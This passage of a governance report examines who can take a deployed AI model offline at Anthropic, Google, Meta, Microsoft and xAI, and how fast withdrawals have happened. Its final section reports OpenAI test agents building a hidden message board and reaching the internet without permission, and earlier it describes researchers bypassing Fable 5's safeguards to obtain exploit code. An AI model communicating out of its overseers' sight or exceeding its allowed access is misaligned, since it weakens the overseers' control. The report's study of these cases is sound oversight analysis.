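| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
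| F (one share) | The founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

Anthropic's prospectus, formally its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists the election of directors "other than the Class T directors" as a general matter. The founders therefore can't vote out a director chosen by the trust, and the trust has no vote on the other three.

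The founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC, whose members are Amodei, his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan. According to Protos, a majority of members decides how the share votes, so any four of the seven can direct it. If they can't reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. If four founders left and the majority rule still applied, two of the remaining three could direct most of the votes in the company.

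The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. With the Class F share, the seven could together cast roughly 61 per cent of the general votes. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this would barely reduce their control because the Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote regardless of what else they own.

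Anthropic's outside investors have almost no say. Even if they all objected to the directors withdrawing a profitable model, they couldn't remove a director without the support of the founders or the trust.

### The trustees and the directors

The trust has five seats, one of which is empty. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

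In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. But replacing directors is partly a governance task, and Bernanke has more experience than most people of acting quickly on incomplete evidence. The trustees would first have to decide whether a few dozen conversations about culturing a pathogen showed a serious fault, and that would be the difficult part.

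Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on the board, and Daniela, the company's president, chairs it. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. The other directors include Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the White House during Donald Trump's first term. In the spring of 2026, Yasmin Razavi held a seat elected by stockholders.

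The trust has the right to elect four directors but has been slow to use it in full. By one outside count, it had chosen three of the six directors who remained after Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026: Hastings, Narasimhan and probably Liddell. A motion fails on a tied vote, so if the trust's three directors wanted to withdraw a model and the other three refused, the trust would have to fill its fourth seat before the motion could pass.

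The trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested, but the directors they elect don't have to be. Hastings has 9,410 shares as restricted stock units. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, and Liddell proposed to buy $3 million worth. The trustees therefore influence the board only through directors who may lose money when the company takes a model offline.

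### How the trust could force a withdrawal

Suppose the Saturday case happens at Anthropic. The trustees want the model withdrawn, and Amodei refuses.

The trustees first have to learn about the problem. The Responsible Scaling Policy entitles them to regular briefings, which could mean monthly or quarterly, on matters related to Anthropic's Risk Reports, including model training and safeguards. The policy doesn't require anyone to tell a trustee when a safeguard fails, and the duty to notify the board promptly of serious violations doesn't extend to the trust. The trustees would probably learn of the problem from a worried director or the news.

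The trustees could then call Amodei and the directors. Anthropic has described the trust's job as choosing directors and advising the board and the company's leadership, so the trustees may recommend a withdrawal, but Amodei has no duty to follow their advice.

The trustees' best chance would be to persuade the four directors they elected. Those four are a majority of the full board and could order the withdrawal without replacing anyone. They might listen carefully because the trustees could remove them. The board could meet by telephone that night, although its bylaws determine who may call a meeting at short notice, and its chair is the chief executive's sister.

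Now suppose two of the four agree with the trustees and two side with Amodei, so that a motion to take the model offline fails by five votes to two. The trustees would need to replace the two who sided with Amodei. If they only removed them, the motion would still fail by three votes to two. If they also filled one of the empty seats with a director who agreed with them, the vote would tie at three each. If they filled both that way, the motion would pass by four votes to three.

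The trustees first have to agree among themselves. If they decide by majority, they could deadlock two to two while one seat is empty. Once they agree, the paperwork could be quick, because the trust is the only holder of Class T stock and Delaware's default rules let stockholders remove and elect directors by written consent, without a meeting. A company's certificate of incorporation can impose stricter rules, so any notice period that applied to the trust would lengthen this step.

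Finding the new directors would probably take longer than appointing them. Unless the trustees keep a list of people who have already agreed to serve, they would have to recruit two candidates willing to join a divided board during an emergency, perhaps to overrule one of the industry's best-known chief executives. The new directors would also have to learn the facts before voting. Even with a list ready, the process could easily take several days.

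The trustees can't tell the new directors how to vote, either. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, and someone who joined the board to withdraw a model might read the evidence and conclude that the concern was unfounded. Only a board resolution would oblige Amodei to act. If he still refused, the board would have to dismiss him, which the trust can't do directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

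The trust can appoint directors to Anthropic's board but has no veto over deployed models. The threat of being replaced may influence the current directors. The trust is not known to have removed a director, so nobody can say how seriously they take that threat.

To enforce an order, the board would also have to overcome the founders' practical authority. Brown is the chief compute officer, McCandlish the chief architect and Kaplan the chief science officer. They and their staff know how the company's systems work, and an interim chief executive would have trouble running Anthropic without them. OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that it is hard to dismiss a leader whose colleagues want him back. At Anthropic, the dismissed leader's closest colleagues would also control most of the general votes.

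However, the seven founders may not agree with one another. Olah leads research into how models work internally, and in 2024 Kaplan took charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. If some founders thought a model was dangerous, Amodei might find it hard to resist a board order that they supported.

### Where the trust has an approval right

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve Risk Reports by themselves. The trust has a stronger power over reports that involve what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models create anyway.

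Suppose Anthropic's model gives a would-be attacker real help, but two competitors offer models that give almost as much. Withdrawing Anthropic's model might then protect very few people, because attackers could switch. This reasoning can be correct, but every developer can use it at the same time, and each could conclude that its own dangerous model makes no difference. It therefore makes sense to require approval from people further from the competition.

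If Anthropic judges that the industry's overall level of risk is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its report. It must also explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report, so the trustees can refuse even when every director is in favour.

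This is an approval right, and as worded it partly covers models already in use. Anthropic must analyse the benefits of "continuing to maintain our existing models", so it could ask the trustees to accept the risk of a model that customers have used for months. But the policy requires their approval of the report, and it doesn't specify what happens to the model if they refuse. Amodei might feel obliged to withdraw it, or he could keep it online while his staff wrote a better report.

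Someone must also decide when marginal risk plays a major role, but the policy doesn't specifically assign that task to anyone. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the decision probably falls to him. He and Amodei would then be judging whether their own approval was sufficient. They might honestly describe the comparison with competitors as useful background, and the trust would then only receive the report.

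The board can also change the rule itself, because it must consult the trust before amending the Responsible Scaling Policy but doesn't need the trust's consent. The trustees could respond by replacing the directors who voted for the change, so their power to appoint directors protects their approval right. It would still be safer to write the approval right into a document that the board couldn't amend alone.

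The trust can also require Anthropic to arrange an external review, public or private, of all or part of a Risk Report. This power appears to date from an April 2026 amendment. The trust must approve the reviewers, who need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic will withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.

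This power is valuable because the trustees are mostly not AI specialists, and it lets them avoid relying entirely on the company's own experts. But it is too slow for the Saturday case. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, and METR's review of the August 2026 report did not appear until November. The trust's right also covers only Risk Reports, so the trustees couldn't clearly use it to demand an investigation of an incident between two reports.

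### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and a committee can usually meet faster than a full board. The committee's members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters report on the filing, carried in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The report does not give the committee's powers.

Under Delaware law, the board could authorise these two directors to take a model offline. They could then do so in one telephone call, and Amodei would need the full board to reverse their order. Without that authorisation, the committee is only advisory. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives approval rights to the board as a whole and none to this committee.

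Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, looked in the prospectus for a rule on who decides whether to release a dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for management to defer to the board. If the board has no reserved right over releases, a board committee probably has none over models already in use. The authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is clearer, because written agreements with two attorneys general allow it at least to halt releases.

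One advantage of the committee's membership is that Narasimhan works in an industry that already faces this problem. Drug companies sometimes have to withdraw a medicine that many patients rely on because of a few reports of serious side effects. But he also runs Novartis, and the committee couldn't act if either of its two members was unavailable, because a majority requires both.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

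According to Mowshowitz, one of the main lessons of the prospectus is that the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the trust. If that meant they could reverse any decision the trustees made, the trustees' power to appoint directors would have little effect.

According to the prospectus, the founders' Class F share doesn't vote on the directors chosen by the trust, and the employees' Class E shares vote "only on certain limited matters". If the trustees replaced two directors, the founders and employees would have no ordinary vote to reinstate the directors they removed.

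A narrower version of the claim is plausible. The founders and employees, voting together, may be able to weaken or abolish the trust even though they can't overturn its individual decisions. The prospectus gives the trust authority over its directors "generally", which leaves room for exceptions, and a vote on changing the trust's powers would be a natural use for a special class of employee shares. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

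Amending the certificate of incorporation would still take time. Delaware law ordinarily requires the directors to propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the directors. A class of shares also normally gets its own vote on an amendment that would damage its special rights. Any route around the trustees would have to be set up in advance, and a listed company would need to inform its stockholders and organise the vote. By then, the board could have taken the model offline and found out whether the suspected fault was real.

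Trustees who expect the founders and staff to strip the trust of its powers after one unpopular withdrawal might nevertheless hold back and save those powers for a worse emergency. They would be more likely to act if they thought many employees agreed with them, because the founders would then have trouble getting enough votes.

### Older doubts about the trust

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), presented it as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". The trust could not elect a majority of the board immediately. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its share of the board would grow as certain dates passed and the company met funding milestones.

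The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic's stockholders could overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that the company hadn't published the details. It also said Anthropic had never publicly demonstrated that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a follow-up to the essay by the same author, describes the certificate, which the author obtained from the State of Delaware. The certificate contained the voting thresholds for changing the trust's powers under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of stockholders make changes without the trustees' consent. The author found nothing alarming and counted this slightly in the trust's favour, but thought the main concerns remained.

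The trust also looked weak because it seemed to be neglecting its main power, which is to appoint people. Two of the original trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano (who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee), left in December 2023 and April 2024. A forum version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained that the trust had replaced neither of them and had also left a board seat unfilled.

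The trust is in a better position now. It can elect a majority of the board, its Class T share has no expiry date, and it has gained rights under the Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Bernanke and Stubbs have filled vacancies, although one remains. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose experience in law and international affairs Shah had praised when he joined, was no longer a trustee in October 2026. The public filing made the main terms of the arrangement easier to check.

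It is harder to tell whether the trustees are independent of the founders. Existing trustees choose new ones, including Bernanke, but the founders helped choose the first group. Frazier thinks this could either preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence, and he calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". None of the four current trustees is known to have opposed the founders publicly, which could mean that they are too deferential or that they have had no serious reason to object.

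### What the stock listing changes

Anthropic remains a public benefit corporation after its listing, so its directors may still put the safety of others ahead of profit. Its prospectus warns investors that the company's structure could produce decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Because of this disclosure, investors who lose money when a model goes offline will find it hard to claim they weren't warned.

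Suing the directors is nevertheless easier than it was before the listing. Stockholders then needed a 2 per cent stake, which would have been worth about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported. They now need only $2 million of shares. A claim over a carefully considered withdrawal would probably fail, but the threat of one could make the directors slower and more cautious when they have little time to decide.

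Anthropic could afford a short withdrawal. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, or roughly $180 million a day, and its cash on hand at $131 billion. Taking every model offline for a weekend would cost about $365 million in sales, less than 0.3 per cent of that cash. Withdrawing only one model would cost less, provided customers came back.

Withdrawing a model for months would make it harder for Anthropic to meet its contractual obligations, which the amended prospectus lists at $895.4 billion and which require growing revenue. Its business partners, including Amazon and Google, hold Class N shares without ordinary votes, but Anthropic would still have to negotiate with them if its income fell. Employees who own shares could lose more of their savings the longer the model stayed offline. These pressures don't depend on voting rights. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees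 had no vote when they helped bring Altman back.

A smaller effect of the listing is that Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the board committee that handles nominations. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work but exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power to elect directors, which is meant to keep the board independent of commercial interests, therefore allows an executive to help nominate them. Her influence over the four board seats the trust fills should be limited, since the trustees decide who gets them.

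Once most of the founders have gone, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove the directors of such a board only for cause, meaning serious misconduct or something similar. Refusing to withdraw a model would probably not qualify. Unless Anthropic's certificate preserves the trust's right to remove directors without cause, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who kept a dangerous model online.

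## Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no published equivalent of Anthropic's trust or of the nonprofit committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. The first three develop AI models inside much larger businesses, and xAI belongs to SpaceX. The chief executive and board who have the final say over a deployed model are therefore also responsible for other products, such as a search engine, a social network or a satellite service. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls most of the votes that elect the board.

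### Google

Google DeepMind, the division that develops Google's Gemini models, bases its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections, for instance by helping people with modest resources carry out a biological attack. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, is the newest on Google DeepMind's public list. It added some lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

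When a model reaches a threshold, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. For a Critical Capability Level they also write a safety case, an argument that the severe risks are now acceptable. Google may deploy the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. This is an approval right, but the framework doesn't identify who holds it. Its governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and points out that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

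Version 2.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, named three councils as examples of bodies that would approve the company's response to a dangerous capability: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The current version names none. The councils may well still meet, but outsiders can't tell whether they decide or only advise, or whether an executive can overrule them.

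The approval right also seems to end at release, because the framework's glossary defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". If the model in the Saturday case were a Gemini model that Google had judged to be below the biological thresholds, its risk would count as acceptable under the framework, and the governance function would never have had to approve its release. The alarming conversations would suggest that the original judgement was wrong. Google DeepMind says it tries to learn from such incidents, and it may update its risk assessments and safeguards.

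If the model did have a safety case, staff would have to submit any material change in it for review. But the only result given in the framework is that the review "might result in updates to the related residual risk assessment or safety case". Google could hardly justify keeping a model online after its safety case had failed, but the framework includes no step for withdrawing it.

The framework is somewhat firmer about models that Google's own staff use. One threshold covers models that can recognise their circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would undermine human control. Once a model reaches this threshold, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research. Google commits to adding safeguards if the internal risk would otherwise be unacceptable. This commitment continues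 after deployment, but it doesn't require Google to stop using the model.

Under its framework, Google can also conclude that its own model adds little risk if a competitor's similarly capable model with weaker protections is already public. Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on this argument, whereas Google requires no additional approval.

### Who controls the running Gemini service

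The framework doesn't address whether Google DeepMind or Google's product divisions can switch off a deployed model. Gemini models run in a chatbot app, in Google Search and in services that Google Cloud sells to businesses. Google moved the app's team into Google DeepMind in 2024, several months after suspending Gemini's generation of images of people. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is therefore responsible for the models and the app, while Search and Cloud have their own executives.

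Hassabis could probably withdraw a model from the app on his own authority. To remove it everywhere, he would need the other divisions' cooperation or an order from Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google hasn't published a rule on whether Google DeepMind can require a product division to stop using a model. Without such a rule, the app might stop giving advice on pathogens on Saturday night while business customers continued to receive it from the same model.

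Google's framework suggests measures for protecting dangerous models, including a security team that can respond to incidents around the clock. These measures are meant to stop outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing a model. They don't give the security team authority to withdraw a model that is giving customers dangerous answers.

Alphabet's board can overrule Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so directors would probably want their support before dismissing him. Pichai doesn't have that voting power, so he is easier to overrule than Meta's chief executive.

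### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more specific about who decides on releases. It gives the decision to the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk, who can approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. A later passage requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment, so the director probably can't approve a release alone. A multidisciplinary team may review the evidence first, but it only advises.

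Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer in 2025. He and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rebuilt the company's AI team, and its efforts to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be accelerating (Fortune, 2026). Wang is responsible both for producing competitive models and for deciding whether they are safe enough to release. He also supervises the director of alignment and risk, who assesses how dangerous the models are. The framework requires Wang to give the director enough staff, money and computing power, but it doesn't protect the director from being overruled or dismissed.

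Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the framework on 8 April, says that automated systems monitor live traffic so that staff can deal with unexpected problems quickly. According to the framework, Meta has an incident response programme and will promptly update a model's public safety report after a major incident. The framework's rules on deployment decisions and its passage on incident response do not identify anyone who can withdraw a model.

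Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems that could have a significant impact on the real world. It plans to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including that they should accept being shut down, but it hasn't said which of its employees may order a shutdown.

Meta is developing a protocol that will let employees report Wang, anonymously if they wish, when they think he is wrong to keep a model online. But all reports will ultimately go to Wang, the director and Meta's internal governance team. At Anthropic, at least one person who receives complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be a board member.

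### Zuckerberg's votes and the delayed Muse model

Zuckerberg can overrule Wang, and hardly anyone can overrule him, because he is Meta's chairman and chief executive and controls a majority of the shareholder vote. Most of his shares carry ten votes each. The directors could legally order him to take a model offline, but he could then vote them out and have their replacements reverse the decision. The framework describes the board as overseeing "product and regulatory compliance" and doesn't reserve any decision about a model for the board.

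Zuckerberg's control can also make caution easier. In September 2026, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that Meta had postponed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. A delay risks leaving Meta further behind its competitors, and a chief executive whom investors can't dismiss is in a good position to accept that risk.

The delay is limited evidence, though. Zuckerberg mentioned it while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, so he had a reason to present Meta's restraint as sufficient. Meta doesn't appear to have published who ordered the delay, what the tests had found or whether Wang's team had recommended it. Delaying a release also took no service away from existing users, whereas withdrawing Muse Spark, released in April, would disable the assistant in the Meta AI app and cut off the developers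 who use the model in their own products.

Meta's framework also covers open releases, in which the company publishes a model's weights. Wang could stop Meta from running such a model in its own apps, but he couldn't take back copies that others had downloaded, so approving the release is Meta's last chance to prevent harm.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026), which shares its name with an OpenAI document, gives the final decision on deployment to the "Executive Officers" responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation to deploy on the grounds that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and Microsoft can deploy it securely. They must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to discover everything the model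 could do.

Microsoft doesn't name these officers or say how many there are. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton (Microsoft, *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2026), reviews changes to the framework, but it doesn't include her among the people who approve a model. Microsoft also describes a "central pre-release oversight process" that checks whether teams have dealt with a model's risks.

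The provision on delegates could be useful when an executive officer is unavailable, such as at the weekend or on a plane, because a deputy given full authority in advance can decide instead. But the framework describes authority to approve a recommendation for deployment, and a delegate might reasonably wonder whether that includes reversing a deployment.

Microsoft's framework says that if the company identifies a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it "will pause development and deployment" until safeguards have improved enough. This comes close to a rule on withdrawal. Deployment normally continues after launch, which suggests that the rule covers models already in use. An executive who kept such a model online would be breaking the company's published policy.

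The wider reading of the rule fits the text better, since Microsoft doesn't limit the rule to planned deployments or new models. There is also a case for a narrower reading, because the rule comes at the end of a passage on retesting a model after staff have added safeguards, which normally happens before release, and resembles the commitments to halt deployment plans that METR found in many companies' frameworks.

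Even on the wider reading, someone must first decide that Microsoft can't mitigate the risk. The framework sets no deadline for that decision, so in the Saturday case engineers might spend days trying new filters before anyone admitted that the filters had failed. Microsoft screens its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities at least every six months. It also has separate procedures for serious incidents, but it hasn't published who can order a stop under them.

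Satya Nadella is both chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, but the other directors could overrule or dismiss him, and the company has no controlling shareholder who could reverse their decision. The directors would still face the practical problems that OpenAI's board had in 2023.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's framework covers the models Microsoft develops, and other companies' models if Microsoft retrains them using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud service, seem to fall outside the framework unless Microsoft retrains them that heavily.

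Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. It is probably the "DSB" in the court documents about GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman allegedly allowed to skip a safety review. A joint board makes sense because both companies can offer the same model to different customers. If OpenAI withdrew a model from ChatGPT, customers might still have access to it through Azure until Microsoft withdrew it too.

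The board's current status is unclear. Microsoft's February 2026 framework doesn't mention it, and neither company appears to have announced the board's closure or explained what it now does. Its role was to review releases, and no published rule allows it to withdraw a deployed model.

### xAI

xAI has the clearest text on withdrawal of the four. Under the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, the company may revoke the accounts of users involved in a critical incident. If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk", xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response. That describes the Saturday case well, since engineers could take the model offline while they worked out which answers to block. xAI has shut its Grok chatbot down temporarily before, as National Law Review notes.

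The word "may" leaves xAI free to do nothing, and the framework doesn't identify who decides. It assigns "risk owners" to mitigate particular risks and watch for critical incidents, but it doesn't name them, specify how many there are or authorise them to order a shutdown. It also doesn't name the person who makes the final decision on a release.

It has also become harder to show that a model has failed xAI's own standard. In its previous framework, xAI (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was very lenient, but an employee could at least have pointed to a number. The June version contains no such figures and relies on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

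SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and holds a majority of its votes. xAI is a limited liability company, which isn't required to have a board, so the directors with formal authority over Musk are SpaceX's. The framework doesn't mention SpaceX or its board.

### The four companies compared

| Company | Final decision on deployment | Advisory bodies | Who can overrule the chief executive | Text on withdrawal |
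| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | An unnamed "governance function" | None named in the current framework | Alphabet's board; the founders hold about half the votes | None; a review may update the risk assessment |
| Meta | Chief AI officer | Multidisciplinary reviewers | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace it | None in the rules on deployment decisions or incidents |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Deployment Safety Board, status unpublished | The board | "Will pause" deployment if it can't mitigate a risk |
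| xAI | Not published | None published; unnamed risk owners handle incidents | SpaceX's board, but Musk controls most votes | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system |

### Whether one person should have the final say

Concentrated control lets a company withdraw a model quickly. Zuckerberg or Musk can order a model offline at any hour with one phone call, and the people who receive the order know that no one will reverse it. He can act on weak evidence without first persuading a committee, and investors can't remove him for the lost revenue. OpenAI's directors had none of these advantages when they dismissed Altman.

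The drawback is that the model stays online if he refuses to withdraw it. His directors may have the legal right to overrule him, but they keep their seats only as long as he wants them there. Employees could resign, go to the press or disobey, but these are slower and less reliable than an order. He may also hear about problems late. In Aghion and Tirole's economic model, subordinates have less reason to investigate when they expect the boss to decide without them.

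Suppose, for illustration, that the controlling owner has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable in time and, if reached, a 70 per cent chance of agreeing to withdraw a dangerous model. The chance that the model goes offline is then 63 per cent. If a second person with the same chances can also order a stop alone, and the two decide independently, it rises to 86 per cent. Neither has to wait for the other, so the company can share the authority without losing speed.

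The drawback is more false alarms. If each would wrongly withdraw a safe model 10 per cent of the time when reached, the chance of an unnecessary withdrawal rises from 9 to 17 per cent. That increase may be acceptable if the stop lasts a few hours, but it may not be if the stop interrupts hospitals or lasts for weeks.

So the need for speed justifies letting one person stop a model without anyone else's approval, but it does little to justify limiting that power to a single person. The benefit of giving a second person the power also depends on how independent they are. Meta's director of alignment and risk works under Wang, who works for Zuckerberg, and a director who expected Zuckerberg to quickly reverse an order to stop a model might never give it.

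## How quickly a model has been withdrawn in practice

Before a company can take a dangerous model offline, somebody has to notice the problem, tell a person with the authority to act, get an order from that person and find engineers to carry it out. The response time therefore has four parts:

- *Detection* lasts from the start of the problem until a person or a monitoring program notices it.
- *Escalation* lasts until the news reaches someone who can order a stop.
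- *Decision* lasts until that person gives the order.
- *Execution* lasts until the last user loses access.

In the Saturday case, suppose the monitoring program takes six hours to flag the conversations about culturing a pathogen. The engineer then spends five hours trying to reach the chief executive, who takes two hours to decide, and the shutdown takes one more. By then, the model has been giving dangerous advice for 14 hours. Better shutdown software could save at most one of those hours, while letting the engineer order the shutdown herself would save at least five.

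Outsiders can seldom measure all four parts, because companies disclose when they removed a model but rarely when an employee first became worried about it. The public record also leaves out faults that nobody noticed and models that management knowingly left running, so it probably makes companies look quicker than they are.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Customers could use Fable 5 the same day through Anthropic and the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and others, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*.

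Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that an urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, set off a scramble in the White House. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials, according to the law firm Steptoe. It is unclear how much Anthropic's management knew before the government acted.

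At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Steptoe explains that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

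*The US government switched off Anthropic's most powerful model*, an article in the newsletter The AI Corner, puts the cut-off at roughly 10 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. It is a weak source and the only one that gives an hour, but Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access, and by the following afternoon Bloomberg reported that the company had done so. The four and a half hours include whatever time executives and lawyers spent reading the letter and working out how to comply, so the engineers may have needed much less.

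The suspension of Fable 5 is good evidence about how a company carries out a withdrawal, but not about its willingness to stop, because Anthropic objected to the order and would evidently have kept the model online without it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

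People still disagree about whether that would have been a mistake. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. A group of security leaders asked the administration to lift the controls. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, sided with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

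Restoring the models took much longer than removing them. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says it succeeds in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic disabled it.

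Anthropic could not end the suspension without the government's consent, so a voluntary withdrawal might be shorter. But an executive deciding whether to withdraw a model has to consider both how quickly engineers can turn it off and how long the repair might take.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff could stop a group of misbehaving agents within hours, but they took weeks to recognise that they should. OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them, so stopping them would not have taken a service away from anyone. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using, but the copies in the test had reduced safeguards.

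The problem began in training, when an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server on 12 May. Over the following weeks, such notes grew into an improvised message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

On Saturday 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required". A faster alarm would not have helped, because they understood much of what was happening but underestimated it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone more senior reviewed their advice. If nobody did, the people on duty that weekend effectively made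 the decision.

The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, took the server offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weakness it had found. On 7 July it restarted the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Because this was not escalated, the leaders approved the restart without the most important piece of evidence.

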